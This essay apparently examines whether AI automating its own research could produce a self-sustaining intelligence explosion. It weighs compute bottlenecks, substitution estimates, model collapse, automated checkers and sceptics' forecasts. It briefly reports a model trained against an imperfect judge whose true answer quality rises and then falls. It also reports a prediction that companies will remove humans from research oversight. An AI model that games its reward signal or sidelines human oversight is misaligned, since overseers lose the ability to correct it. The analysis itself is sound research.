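| 0.25 | 1.26 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83). At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress about 30-fold. Most people would call that an explosion, though a critic can present it as a hard limit on one.

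The acceleration can sustain itself only under stricter conditions. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu derive them for a fixed amount of hardware in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using a version of Jones's research equation. If σ is above 1, the return to research, *r*, has to be above 1, as in the simplest models. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by the weight of labour has to be above 1. If σ is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as technology advances, because otherwise effort approaches its ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find, and the percentage growth rate falls again.

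Whitfill and Wu consider it implausible that ideas get easier to find, because if they did, a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI. The case for self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware therefore depends on whether σ is below 1.

### Attempts to measure the substitution

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over that decade. Companies should have responded by spending a growing share of their research budgets on computing power if the two replace each other well, and a shrinking share if they replace each other poorly. The share grew, and the estimate of σ was 2.58.

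But an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a much larger one. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore counted how many experiments near the size of its largest models each company could afford. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies still spent a larger share of their budgets on computing power. This suggests that extra researchers couldn't replace large experiments. The second estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace large experiments at all.

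The two versions lead to opposite conclusions from data on the same companies. If the first were right, taking model size into account shouldn't have changed its result, which is one reason to distrust it. Another is that its estimate fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently. That is on the other side of the threshold, though within the margin of error.

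The second version has worse data. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that each company always used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Using the wrong constant ratio wouldn't bias the estimates, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong, because the assumption gives every company the same number of large experiments every year. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

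Ho and Whitfill considered the intermediate case, where σ is 1 and the weight of computing power equals its share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, which makes the share 59 per cent. A broader calculation gives about 75 per cent, and Ho and Whitfill chose two-thirds. That leaves labour with a weight of one-third, so *r* has to be above 3 for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

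Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI between 2022 and 2025 fall well short of that. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year, while spending on computing power grew 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. This gives an *r* of about 0.96, or about 0.32 after multiplying by the weight of labour. Their central estimates of *r* based on the number of published papers were above 1, but all of them fall below 1 after the same correction. They warn that the OpenAI figures ignore ideas from academic research, which would probably raise *r* if counted, since academic research has grown more slowly than the companies.

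They want experiments to replace this kind of guesswork. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different computing budgets and see how many improvements each group finds. It could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, but only a few organisations can afford the large runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the much cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

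### How much computing power goes to experiments

Companies behave as if experiments matter. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the runs that produced released models accounted for 9.6 per cent of this spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. The rest went towards experiments, generating training data and training models that the companies never released. OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much in total as either of the two Chinese companies.

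The figures for OpenAI are rough because Epoch AI based them on press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. All three figures also measure spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so their share of the calculations may be smaller than their share of the spending.

Labour may be able to replace experiments even if a company spends heavily on them. The company might run a thousand tests because it needs them all, or because its researchers can't tell in advance which fifty are worth running.

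### Fewer, smaller and better experiments

Davidson and others who think a software explosion is possible mainly reply that better researchers could get more out of the same computers by choosing more promising ideas, designing experiments more carefully, and testing on small models what others test on large ones.

Whitfill and Wu's second model allows for researchers predicting the results of large experiments from smaller ones. If the smaller experiment uses a thousandth of the computing power, the same computers can run a thousand times as many experiments. In the model, this doesn't affect the conditions for an intelligence explosion as long as the factor stays at a thousand. But if each generation of AI is better at such predictions, the factor grows and so does the limit on research effort.

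Forethought adds that better algorithms have made experiments more efficient in the past. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the computing power, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of that kind on its existing computers. Whitfill and Wu's second model excludes this gain because it defines a large experiment by its share of the computing power used to train the largest AI models. Better algorithms make those AI models more capable but don't let a company run more full-size tests. Forethought's argument depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from earlier leading models or always have to test on the current ones.

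Some evidence suggests that the most valuable discoveries do require large tests. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reports research at the University of Chicago which found that the algorithmic improvements that most increase the abilities of large models are roughly the ones that take the most computing power to find and confirm.

Better algorithms may also need larger training runs before they are useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which capability is the training computing power *T* multiplied by either *T* or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. If *T* is 10, raising the quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further, even to 1,000, adds nothing unless *T* also rises. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that past algorithmic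 progress has helped large training runs much more than small ones. But companies may have found such algorithms because they were planning ever larger runs and looked for methods to suit them. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for different ones.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* accounts for fixed hardware. Its simulation, by Davidson and Houlden, treats computing power for experiments as a separate input and holds it constant. It also assumes that about half of recent AI progress came from using more computing power in development. Without that half, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep AI progress at its recent pace.

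### Research judgement

Choosing better experiments takes judgement, which AI labour may not provide. A laboratory that can run 100 large experiments a year will make two discoveries if one in fifty of its ideas works. If its researchers choose better, so that one in ten works, it will make ten with the same computers. A million AI researchers with a success rate of one in fifty would still make only two, because the laboratory could not test their extra ideas.

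*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites an essay in which Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's software, but that choosing which problems matter was still a bottleneck. If that is right, AI can do most of a laboratory's programming without taking over the choice of what to work on. However, this is a company's account of its own product, and Chen and colleagues don't count it as evidence.

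In a survey of 1,250 papers, systems improved themselves most successfully where something reliable, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, could check the answer. They did worst when they relied only on their own assessments. Nearly all the systems worked towards a fixed external standard, and people usually audited the results.

Chen and colleagues divide the human role in setting research directions into judging whether a result is good and deciding what is worth checking. Better checking methods could gradually take over the first part, but not the second. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but it can't determine whether it was worth proving. As a caution about their evidence, they note that outsiders learn about research inside the leading companies only from what those companies publish.

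People may also stay involved because companies want to oversee their systems, but companies can change their minds. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. One professor predicted that once AI can run complete research projects, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies will do all they can to remove the humans. Removing them would end the delay they cause, even if the AI's judgement were still worse than theirs. It would also make mistakes more likely, so progress might not be faster overall.

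### Growth spurts

AI will probably help with some parts of AI development much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause *growth spurts*, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. When that one becomes ten times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls from 100 units to 55. When it becomes a hundred times as efficient, the total falls to 50.5. The overall gain can never be more than twofold, because the other process still uses 50 units. Someone who measured only the early gains might expect the acceleration to continue.

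A spurt can also end because a method is close to perfect. If a program uses a chip at 50 per cent of its theoretical speed, no improvement can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking success takes few resources, for example in making a finished model run faster. They expect it to help less with the basic design of models, which takes a lot of resources to test. If progress speeds up and then stalls, the stall lasts only until AI begins to improve whatever is holding progress back. Such a growth spurt is therefore evidence against the idea that one acceleration leads all the way to superintelligence, but several spurts in a row could still take AI very far.

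### Narrow and broad capabilities

The feedback loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this a *narrow* capability and contrast it with the *broad* capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI improved only slowly at running a factory or negotiating a contract, perhaps because it lacked good data about such work.

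They think a narrow acceleration would probably include mathematics and much of programming, since a computer can check the answers there too. It might also spread beyond these fields. An AI that was only trying to raise its benchmark scores could discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

A narrow acceleration would at best partly support the runaway argument. The fourth and fifth steps could hold for algorithms without producing a superintelligence, which also needs broad capabilities. Measures of algorithmic efficiency could rise sharply in the meantime, so they can't show by themselves that superintelligence is close.

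### Chips, power and capital

The limits of fixed hardware matter less if companies can keep buying more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

Companies have to divide those computers between research and paying customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's capacity was failing to keep up with demand, leaving customers with usage limits and outages. In ten of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers described this trade-off as a reason for companies to keep their best research models to themselves. One said that $100,000 of computing power might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. Automated researchers also take up chips that their experiments need.

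New computing capacity takes a great deal of money and electricity. Data centres are so large that companies describe them by the power they draw, and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, has estimated that one gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. The technology news site The Information puts the total investment needed by 2030 at up to about $7 trillion, and argues that capital has become a tighter constraint than computing power. A suitable site also needs permits and a large power connection, which can't be copied like software. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

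Investors have so far been willing to pay. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders have since provided or promised nearly $50 billion of debt for the programme. For most of this debt, Google or the chip designer Broadcom would cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. But investors also put $4.5 billion into a portion without Broadcom's protection, at an interest rate of 8.5 per cent instead of 5.75. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

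Computing power could become a limit later. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If it tripled every year, it would reach $81 trillion a year after four years, most of the world's current annual output. Computing power can grow somewhat faster than spending because chips keep improving. The leading AI companies now use less than half of the world's chips, so they can also take a larger share, but only until they have nearly all of them. After that, their computing power can grow no faster than the world's total.

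### Revenue and the economic feedback loop

Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of this economic loop to that of the software loop. If software contributed 0.6 and the economic loop 0.5, the total of 1.1 would exceed the threshold of 1, and progress would sustain its own acceleration even though neither loop could do this alone. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has good measurements of the economic loop.

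The loop can work for a single company long before it affects national statistics. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, and such growth makes it easier to pay for the next data centre. But Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies still fund most of their spending with money from investors rather than sales. The loop therefore depends on investors' expectations as well as on what AI can do, and it could weaken if those expectations fell, even while the technology was still improving. It is also slower than the software loop because new buildings take time to construct.

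### The pace of adoption

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will change the world only as fast as people put it to use. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people to use those products. The last stage can take decades, because organisations have to change how they work and because mistakes in areas like medicine can do serious harm. They compare AI to electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

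Recent evidence partly supports them. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

This is a good reason to expect slow effects on the economy as a whole. It is a weaker objection to the feedback loop inside an AI company, which can use a new model for its own research as soon as it is ready, without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. Adoption affects that loop mainly through revenue. A few industries that adopt AI quickly, such as software, have been enough to multiply Anthropic's revenue fivefold in months, but they could hardly pay for spending on the scale of the world economy. If AI companies need to spend that much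 on computing power to keep improving their models, they will also need the slower customers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

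## Whether present training methods can reach superintelligence

More money and computing power help only if today's training methods can turn them into greater intelligence. Nearly every leading AI system of 2026 is built around a large language model (LLM), a network that first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then train it further by rewarding good answers. Some critics accept that machines could one day far exceed human intelligence but think this approach will stall before then. If they are right, the runaway argument does not apply until somebody invents a better approach.

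### LeCun's missing model of the world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, left Meta in 2025 to work on a different kind of AI. According to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), he calls LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His main complaint is that they have no learned model of the physical world. A *world model* takes a situation and a possible action, and predicts what happens next:

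next state = *f*(present state, action)

A system with such a model can predict the results of several actions and choose the best one. You do this when you move a glass away from the edge of a table.

LeCun thinks text contains too little information for a model to learn how the physical world works. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes per second, the child has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large LLM. The comparison overstates the value of sight, since most of what we see is repetitive and children born blind also grow up intelligent. But nobody writes down most of what a child learns about how objects move.

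LeCun's preferred systems predict an abstract summary of the next moment, ignoring details like the movement of each leaf. His former colleagues at Meta released one of them, V-JEPA 2, in 2025. After training on more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data. These tasks were simple, so the approach is promising but much less proven than LLMs.

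It is also unclear whether LLMs lack a world model. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the network's next moves changed to fit the altered position. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), however, trained a similar network on taxi routes in Manhattan. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by its answers was full of impossible streets. When they closed 1 per cent of the real streets, its accuracy fell to 67 per cent.

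So an LLM can learn a good model of a small world, or do well enough with a bad one until something in that world changes. LeCun's objection is serious for robotics and engineering but matters less for improving software. An LLM that couldn't do a physical task such as loading a dishwasher might still help to invent the kind of AI he wants.

### Marcus on reliability

Gary Marcus argues that LLMs will keep making mistakes that no sensible person would make, because they learn statistical patterns instead of the explicit rules and facts they need. He wants developers to combine neural networks with older methods that manipulate symbols according to rules.

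Even rare mistakes matter in long projects. If a system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and one mistake ruins everything, it completes 37 per cent of projects with 100 steps and almost none with 1,000. METR's time horizons conceal the same problem. Suppose a model succeeds at half of all 16-hour tasks, and is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. The length of task at which it succeeds 99 per cent of the time is then

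16 hours × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5) ≈ 14 minutes

A company that wants AI to do months of research unsupervised needs much more than a 50 per cent chance of success.

But a mistake ruins a project only if nobody catches and repairs it. If the system in the first example catches and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, it completes about 90 per cent of the 100-step projects instead of 37 per cent. Rising time horizons suggest that models have become better at avoiding or repairing mistakes, although Marcus can fairly say they are still far from reliable. How much more they can improve depends largely on whether they can tell when they are wrong.

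### Learning from experience

A new employee gets better at the job over the first six months. A deployed LLM can reread its notes and earlier conversations, but it mostly doesn't improve with practice because its parameters stay fixed after release.

Simply continuing to train a network often causes *catastrophic forgetting*, in which it loses old skills as it learns new ones. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to a number and then to add two. It quickly forgot the first task as it learned the second.

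Researchers are working on *continual learning*, which would let a model keep learning while in use without this damage. The survey of self-improvement by Chen and colleagues describes systems that update their parameters while working, including some with a regular "sleep" phase that moves recent experience into long-term memory. Other systems keep a library of written procedures. On one benchmark, procedures written by people raised the success rate by 16.2 percentage points, but those written by LLMs brought no measurable gain. In another experiment, records of past failures sped up later work but sometimes kept a capable system from trying anything different.

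The runaway argument does not depend on models learning on the job, because each new model can learn from its predecessor's work. Companies already release new models every few months, so the lack of continual learning delays the feedback loop but doesn't stop it. This lack is a bigger obstacle to abilities that people acquire only through years of work on the same problem.

### Training on AI output

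A self-improving AI has to learn partly from what AI produces. Suppose that a fact appears in one out of every 1,000 texts, and that a model that mentions it equally often generates 1,000 texts to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If none does, the successor isn't trained on the fact and can't pass it on. Over many generations, this process removes rare things and leaves common ones.

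Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, used it to write a replacement for those articles, trained the next model on the replacement, and so on. When they gave the ninth-generation model a passage about church architecture to continue, it produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Keeping 10 per cent of the original articles in every round prevented most of the damage.

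*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) analyzes a simple case mathematically. If each round's output replaces the earlier data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But if developers add the output to the earlier data, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-round value, because that is the sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …. Experiments with language models and image generators followed the same pattern.

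*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) is more pessimistic. It cites a finding by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that even a tiny fraction of AI-generated data can cause collapse. But "collapse" there means that adding more data stops helping, which is much milder than a model producing nonsense. None of these experiments filtered out bad output before training, as a sensible company would.

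A model also needs outside help to improve a single answer. Jie Huang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to review and correct its own solutions to school mathematics problems. After two rounds, its score fell from 75.9 to 74.7 per cent. When they used the answer key to decide which solutions it should revise, the score rose to 84.3 per cent. Newer models are much better at finding their own mistakes, partly because developers have since trained them on problems with checkable answers.

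Chen and colleagues put more weight on a 2025 experiment called the Mirror Loop. Models from three companies criticised and rewrote their own answers ten times, on four kinds of task. The average change in the text between drafts fell by 55 per cent, from 0.193 to 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single outside check in the third round made the drafts start changing again. Chen and colleagues conclude that without such a check, a model just rephrases itself. But the experiment did not measure whether the answers improved, and a correct answer should stop changing too. The study by Huang and colleagues is better evidence because it counted correct answers.

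Hector Zenil has argued that models must degenerate if the share of outside information shrinks towards zero. Developers can keep the share from shrinking that far, but Chen and colleagues say it is still unknown how little outside information is enough to prevent degeneration.

### What a checker adds

Suppose a model solves a type of problem in 5 per cent of its attempts. If it trains on all its own answers, 95 per cent of its examples are wrong, and the training does not favour correct answers. If a computer program can pick out the correct answers, the model can train on those alone. It is likely to produce at least one, since the chance of doing so in 100 independent attempts at a problem is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. The new information comes from the checker, so a proof verifier or a program test can provide an outside signal without a person's involvement.

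Eric Zelikman and colleagues (2022) used this idea in a method called STaR. They had a model write out its reasoning, trained it on only the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeated the process. On a test of common sense it scored 72.5 per cent, compared with 60 per cent after ordinary training, and almost matched a model 30 times its size. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a much larger gain in January 2025. Training on problems whose answers could be checked automatically raised the score of its model R1-Zero from 15.6 to 71 per cent on a difficult American school mathematics competition.

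The method can't learn from problems the model never solves, because the checker has no successful attempt to select. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained this way did better than the originals when both had one attempt, but that the originals solved more problems when both had hundreds of attempts. The training seemed mostly to make existing abilities reliable. Repeating it could still greatly extend those abilities, since a model that has become reliable at one level may occasionally succeed at the next, which gives the checker something new to select.

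Even perfect tests don't guarantee that a model will improve steadily. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's programming score rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, although the tests used to reward it were sound.

Zhang and colleagues think self-improvement will also need a kind of introspection. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that machines below a threshold of complexity can build only simpler machines, while above it the process could become "explosive". Zhang and colleagues propose that an AI crosses a similar threshold when it can simulate its own workings from a sufficiently complete description, which they say current LLMs can't do. They also prove that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. But developers improve LLMs by testing changes, without such a procedure or a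 complete understanding of the networks. An AI could do the same, so even if the complete self-modification they define requires introspection, the feedback loop in the runaway argument may not.

### Mathematics between 2025 and 2026

Progress in mathematics is the best reply to people who think LLMs have reached their limit. Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

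The two scores come from slightly different tests. Epoch AI found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and its corrected version of Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. But the corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the best model of July 2025 would have solved only about 9 per cent of the rest.

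Unlike FrontierMath problems, open problems have no known answers. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for liquid flow can break down. Alexander already treats this as an established result in his reply to Pinker. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by the same model. Thezvi reported in *AI #189* that they included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, which took an average of about three hours of computing each.

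Many of these manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians then only need to confirm that the Lean version states the problem they care about. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Human experts have to check those results, which can take years. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, waits at least two years after publication before awarding the prize.

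In October 2026, the results with Lean proofs were strong evidence of research ability, and the others were only claims. Those with Lean proofs are enough to show that models went from weak to expert at proving theorems very quickly.

### Work that is hard to check

Chen and colleagues rank the signals a model can learn from. Proof checkers are the most reliable, followed by program tests, then AI judges, and finally the model's own confidence. The more reliable signals apply to fewer tasks. For legal strategy, good writing and the choice of a research question, training mostly has to rely on people or on the two weakest signals.

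In one comparison, AI judges agreed with people about 80 per cent of the time, but they favoured longer answers and their own writing. Training a model on such judgments amplifies these biases. If a judge slightly overrates confident answers, a model trained on its scores gives increasingly confident answers, whether or not they are right. Leo Gao and colleagues (2022) found that as a model is trained against an imperfect judge, the true quality of its answers first rises and then falls.

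Chen and colleagues report the same kind of weakness in translation. When nine LLMs revised their translations of long literary texts in seven language pairs, fluency improved, but accuracy improved much less consistently. In another study, twelve leading models judged 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had already rated for soundness. The models were too optimistic, and the study concluded that they weren't yet reliable enough to screen research alone.

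Many skills have nevertheless improved together, including some whose results are hard to check. Careful reasoning that a model learned from mathematics may help it analyze a contract. But Epoch AI warned that the recent acceleration is clearest in mathematics and programming, so this transfer could be fairly weak.

A lot of work can also be partly checked. A company can try an idea for training AI in a small model and measure the result, even though nobody can write a program that recognises a good idea. Anyone can check a forecast by waiting for the outcome. The delay matters, though, because a model can get feedback on a million proofs in the time it takes to learn the outcome of one five-year drug trial. AI research should therefore benefit more from present methods than diplomacy or medicine, which raises the likelihood of a narrow acceleration like the one Cunningham and colleagues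 describe.

### What the sceptics predicted

Alexander argues that sceptics have been wrong about LLMs too often for us to trust their next prediction. In one of his examples, Marcus noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at questions such as how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add one. Alexander predicted that larger models would avoid such mistakes.

Pinker disagreed in a June 2022 essay, published in Aaronson's (2022) *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. Asked whether every larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before, he wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it". Like Marcus, he thought huge amounts of training data could at best compensate for the lack of a world model. GPT-4 came out nine months later and could add the trophies.

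In the same essay Pinker observed that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake them. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers for submitting a brief that cited nonexistent court cases generated by ChatGPT. Pinker was wrong if he thought people wouldn't use such models for legal work, but Marcus's worry about reliability was justified.

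In 2023 Pinker noted that AI couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. Alexander points out that Pinker added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Current models have no trouble with such questions. Whether they improved exponentially depends on the measure, but METR's time horizon did grow exponentially.

Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. *Gary Marcus vindicated on the limits of scaling?* (2024) reports his claim in November 2024 that events had proved him right, and agrees with it. Since then, the best ECI score has risen from about 142 to 174. Marcus has a partial defence, because he had long said that bigger networks alone wouldn't be enough. Much of the improvement came instead from training with checkers and from letting models use tools such as calculators and program tests. But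 this defence doesn't support a prediction that the current combination of methods will fail.

The choice of measure can mislead a sceptic, as a later example shows. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that returns were diminishing because yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose almost fivefold. But the gains had to shrink, because the best models were already scoring around 90 per cent and no score can exceed 100.

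Pinker has acknowledged some of this. In 2022 he wrote that LLMs had refuted his intuitions about what such networks could do. In September 2026 he again admitted underestimating them, according to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

### What a poor record proves

A sceptic's poor record is a good reason to give less weight to their intuition about what the next model can't do. gwern (2020), in *scaling hypothesis*, complained that many AI researchers would say the same things in public whether or not larger networks led to greater intelligence. If that is true, we can't learn whether scaling works from their doubts, or by assuming the opposite of what they say.

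Sceptics weren't the only people who failed to foresee LLMs. *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) quotes Aaronson, who took Alexander's side in the 2022 debate, as saying that he had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He had thought the idea that enough computing power would lead to human-level AI was one of the stupidest he had ever heard. People who expected fast progress have also made mistakes. In November 2026 Pinker pointed out that 2027, which the scenario AI 2027 had named as its most likely year, was only six weeks away.

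Alexander concludes that we should expect each generation of GPT to be better than the last, and that nobody has a good reason to place the limit just below the human level. This is fair for the next generation, but the record says less about later ones. If all you know is that something has succeeded *k* times in a row, a simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the probability that the next *n* attempts will all succeed as

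(*k* + 1) / (*k* + *n* + 1)

Five improvements took GPT-1 to GPT-6. From these, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 86 per cent that GPT-7 will be better still, 67 per cent that the improvements will continue without a break to GPT-9, and 38 per cent that they will continue for ten more generations. The exact figures mean little, because the rule uses only the record of past successes and we know much more than that. But past success supports the next step better than a long series of steps, and nobody knows how many steps separate current models from superintelligence.

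Most of the failed predictions were also about particular tasks, such as adding trophies. A model's success at one more task can't refute the different claim that LLMs will never become superintelligent. The failures do weaken the reasons behind the predictions, though. Pinker expected the blunders to continue because the models had no world model, but either they acquired one that was good enough or they didn't need one for those tasks.

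In his open letter, Pinker said bets should be about verifiable predictions. Marcus had already made some in May 2022, when he listed five things he thought AI still wouldn't be able to do in 2029. They included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and translating ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI's Lean proofs suggest he may be wrong about the last of these. If he and LeCun are right about why LLMs fall short, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen should be among the last of the five that AI learns to do.

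## How far AI is speeding up AI research so far

An AI that can't cook in an unfamiliar kitchen can still write code for the next AI, and at the leading companies it already does. But the runaway argument also depends on *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up even if human labour and computing power stop growing. If AI tools double the pace of research once and the pace then stays there, progress is faster but the acceleration isn't self-sustaining.

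Most of the evidence comes from inside two companies, and much of it consists of what their employees say about their own work.

### The three terms of the condition

Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself, because an extra ECI point raises research productivity by about 9 per cent and would have to raise it by 15. Their condition multiplies three terms:

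*r* · *ε* · *c* > 1

The first term, *r*, is the return to research. They set it at 1, because research staff, computing power for experiments and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. The last term, *c*, is how much the ECI rises as algorithms improve. They estimated it at 6.5 from how scores rise with training computing power, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points. The middle term, *ε*, is the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point. They had almost no direct data on it, so they solved for the value it would need, 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

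A one-year example shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose algorithms triple in efficiency over the year, and the number of researchers and computers then stops growing. The new models score about 7 points higher. If each point adds 15 per cent to research effort, compounded continuously, effort triples, the increase needed to triple efficiency again. If each point adds 9 per cent, effort rises only 1.9-fold, so efficiency improves by less than a factor of three the next year and the feedback loop fades.

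The 9 per cent comes from a rough comparison. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives ln 4 / 16, or about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the self-reported fourfold figure is very likely too high.

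They also think the return per point is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. That must be true over the long run, because GPT-2 was no use as a research assistant, but it is harder to see in the latest figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model reported in the autumn that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that model is at least as capable as Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 174, it is at least 32 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A twelvefold gain over 32 points is less than 8 per cent per point. Different employees answered different questions in the two surveys, so this doesn't show that the return has stopped rising, but the jump from 4 to 12 is less dramatic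 than it sounds.

The threshold is only as certain as the estimate of *r* used to calculate it. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list a tenfold estimate for the whole process of developing a model. With that figure, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so the loop would already sustain itself. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, and counting that as effort would lower *r* and raise the threshold. The calibration shows how to combine these measurements, but a change in any one of them could change its conclusion.

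### Naam's wider gap

Naam, who concludes that an intelligence explosion will not happen soon, calculated in the same month that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the shortfall is less than a factor of two.

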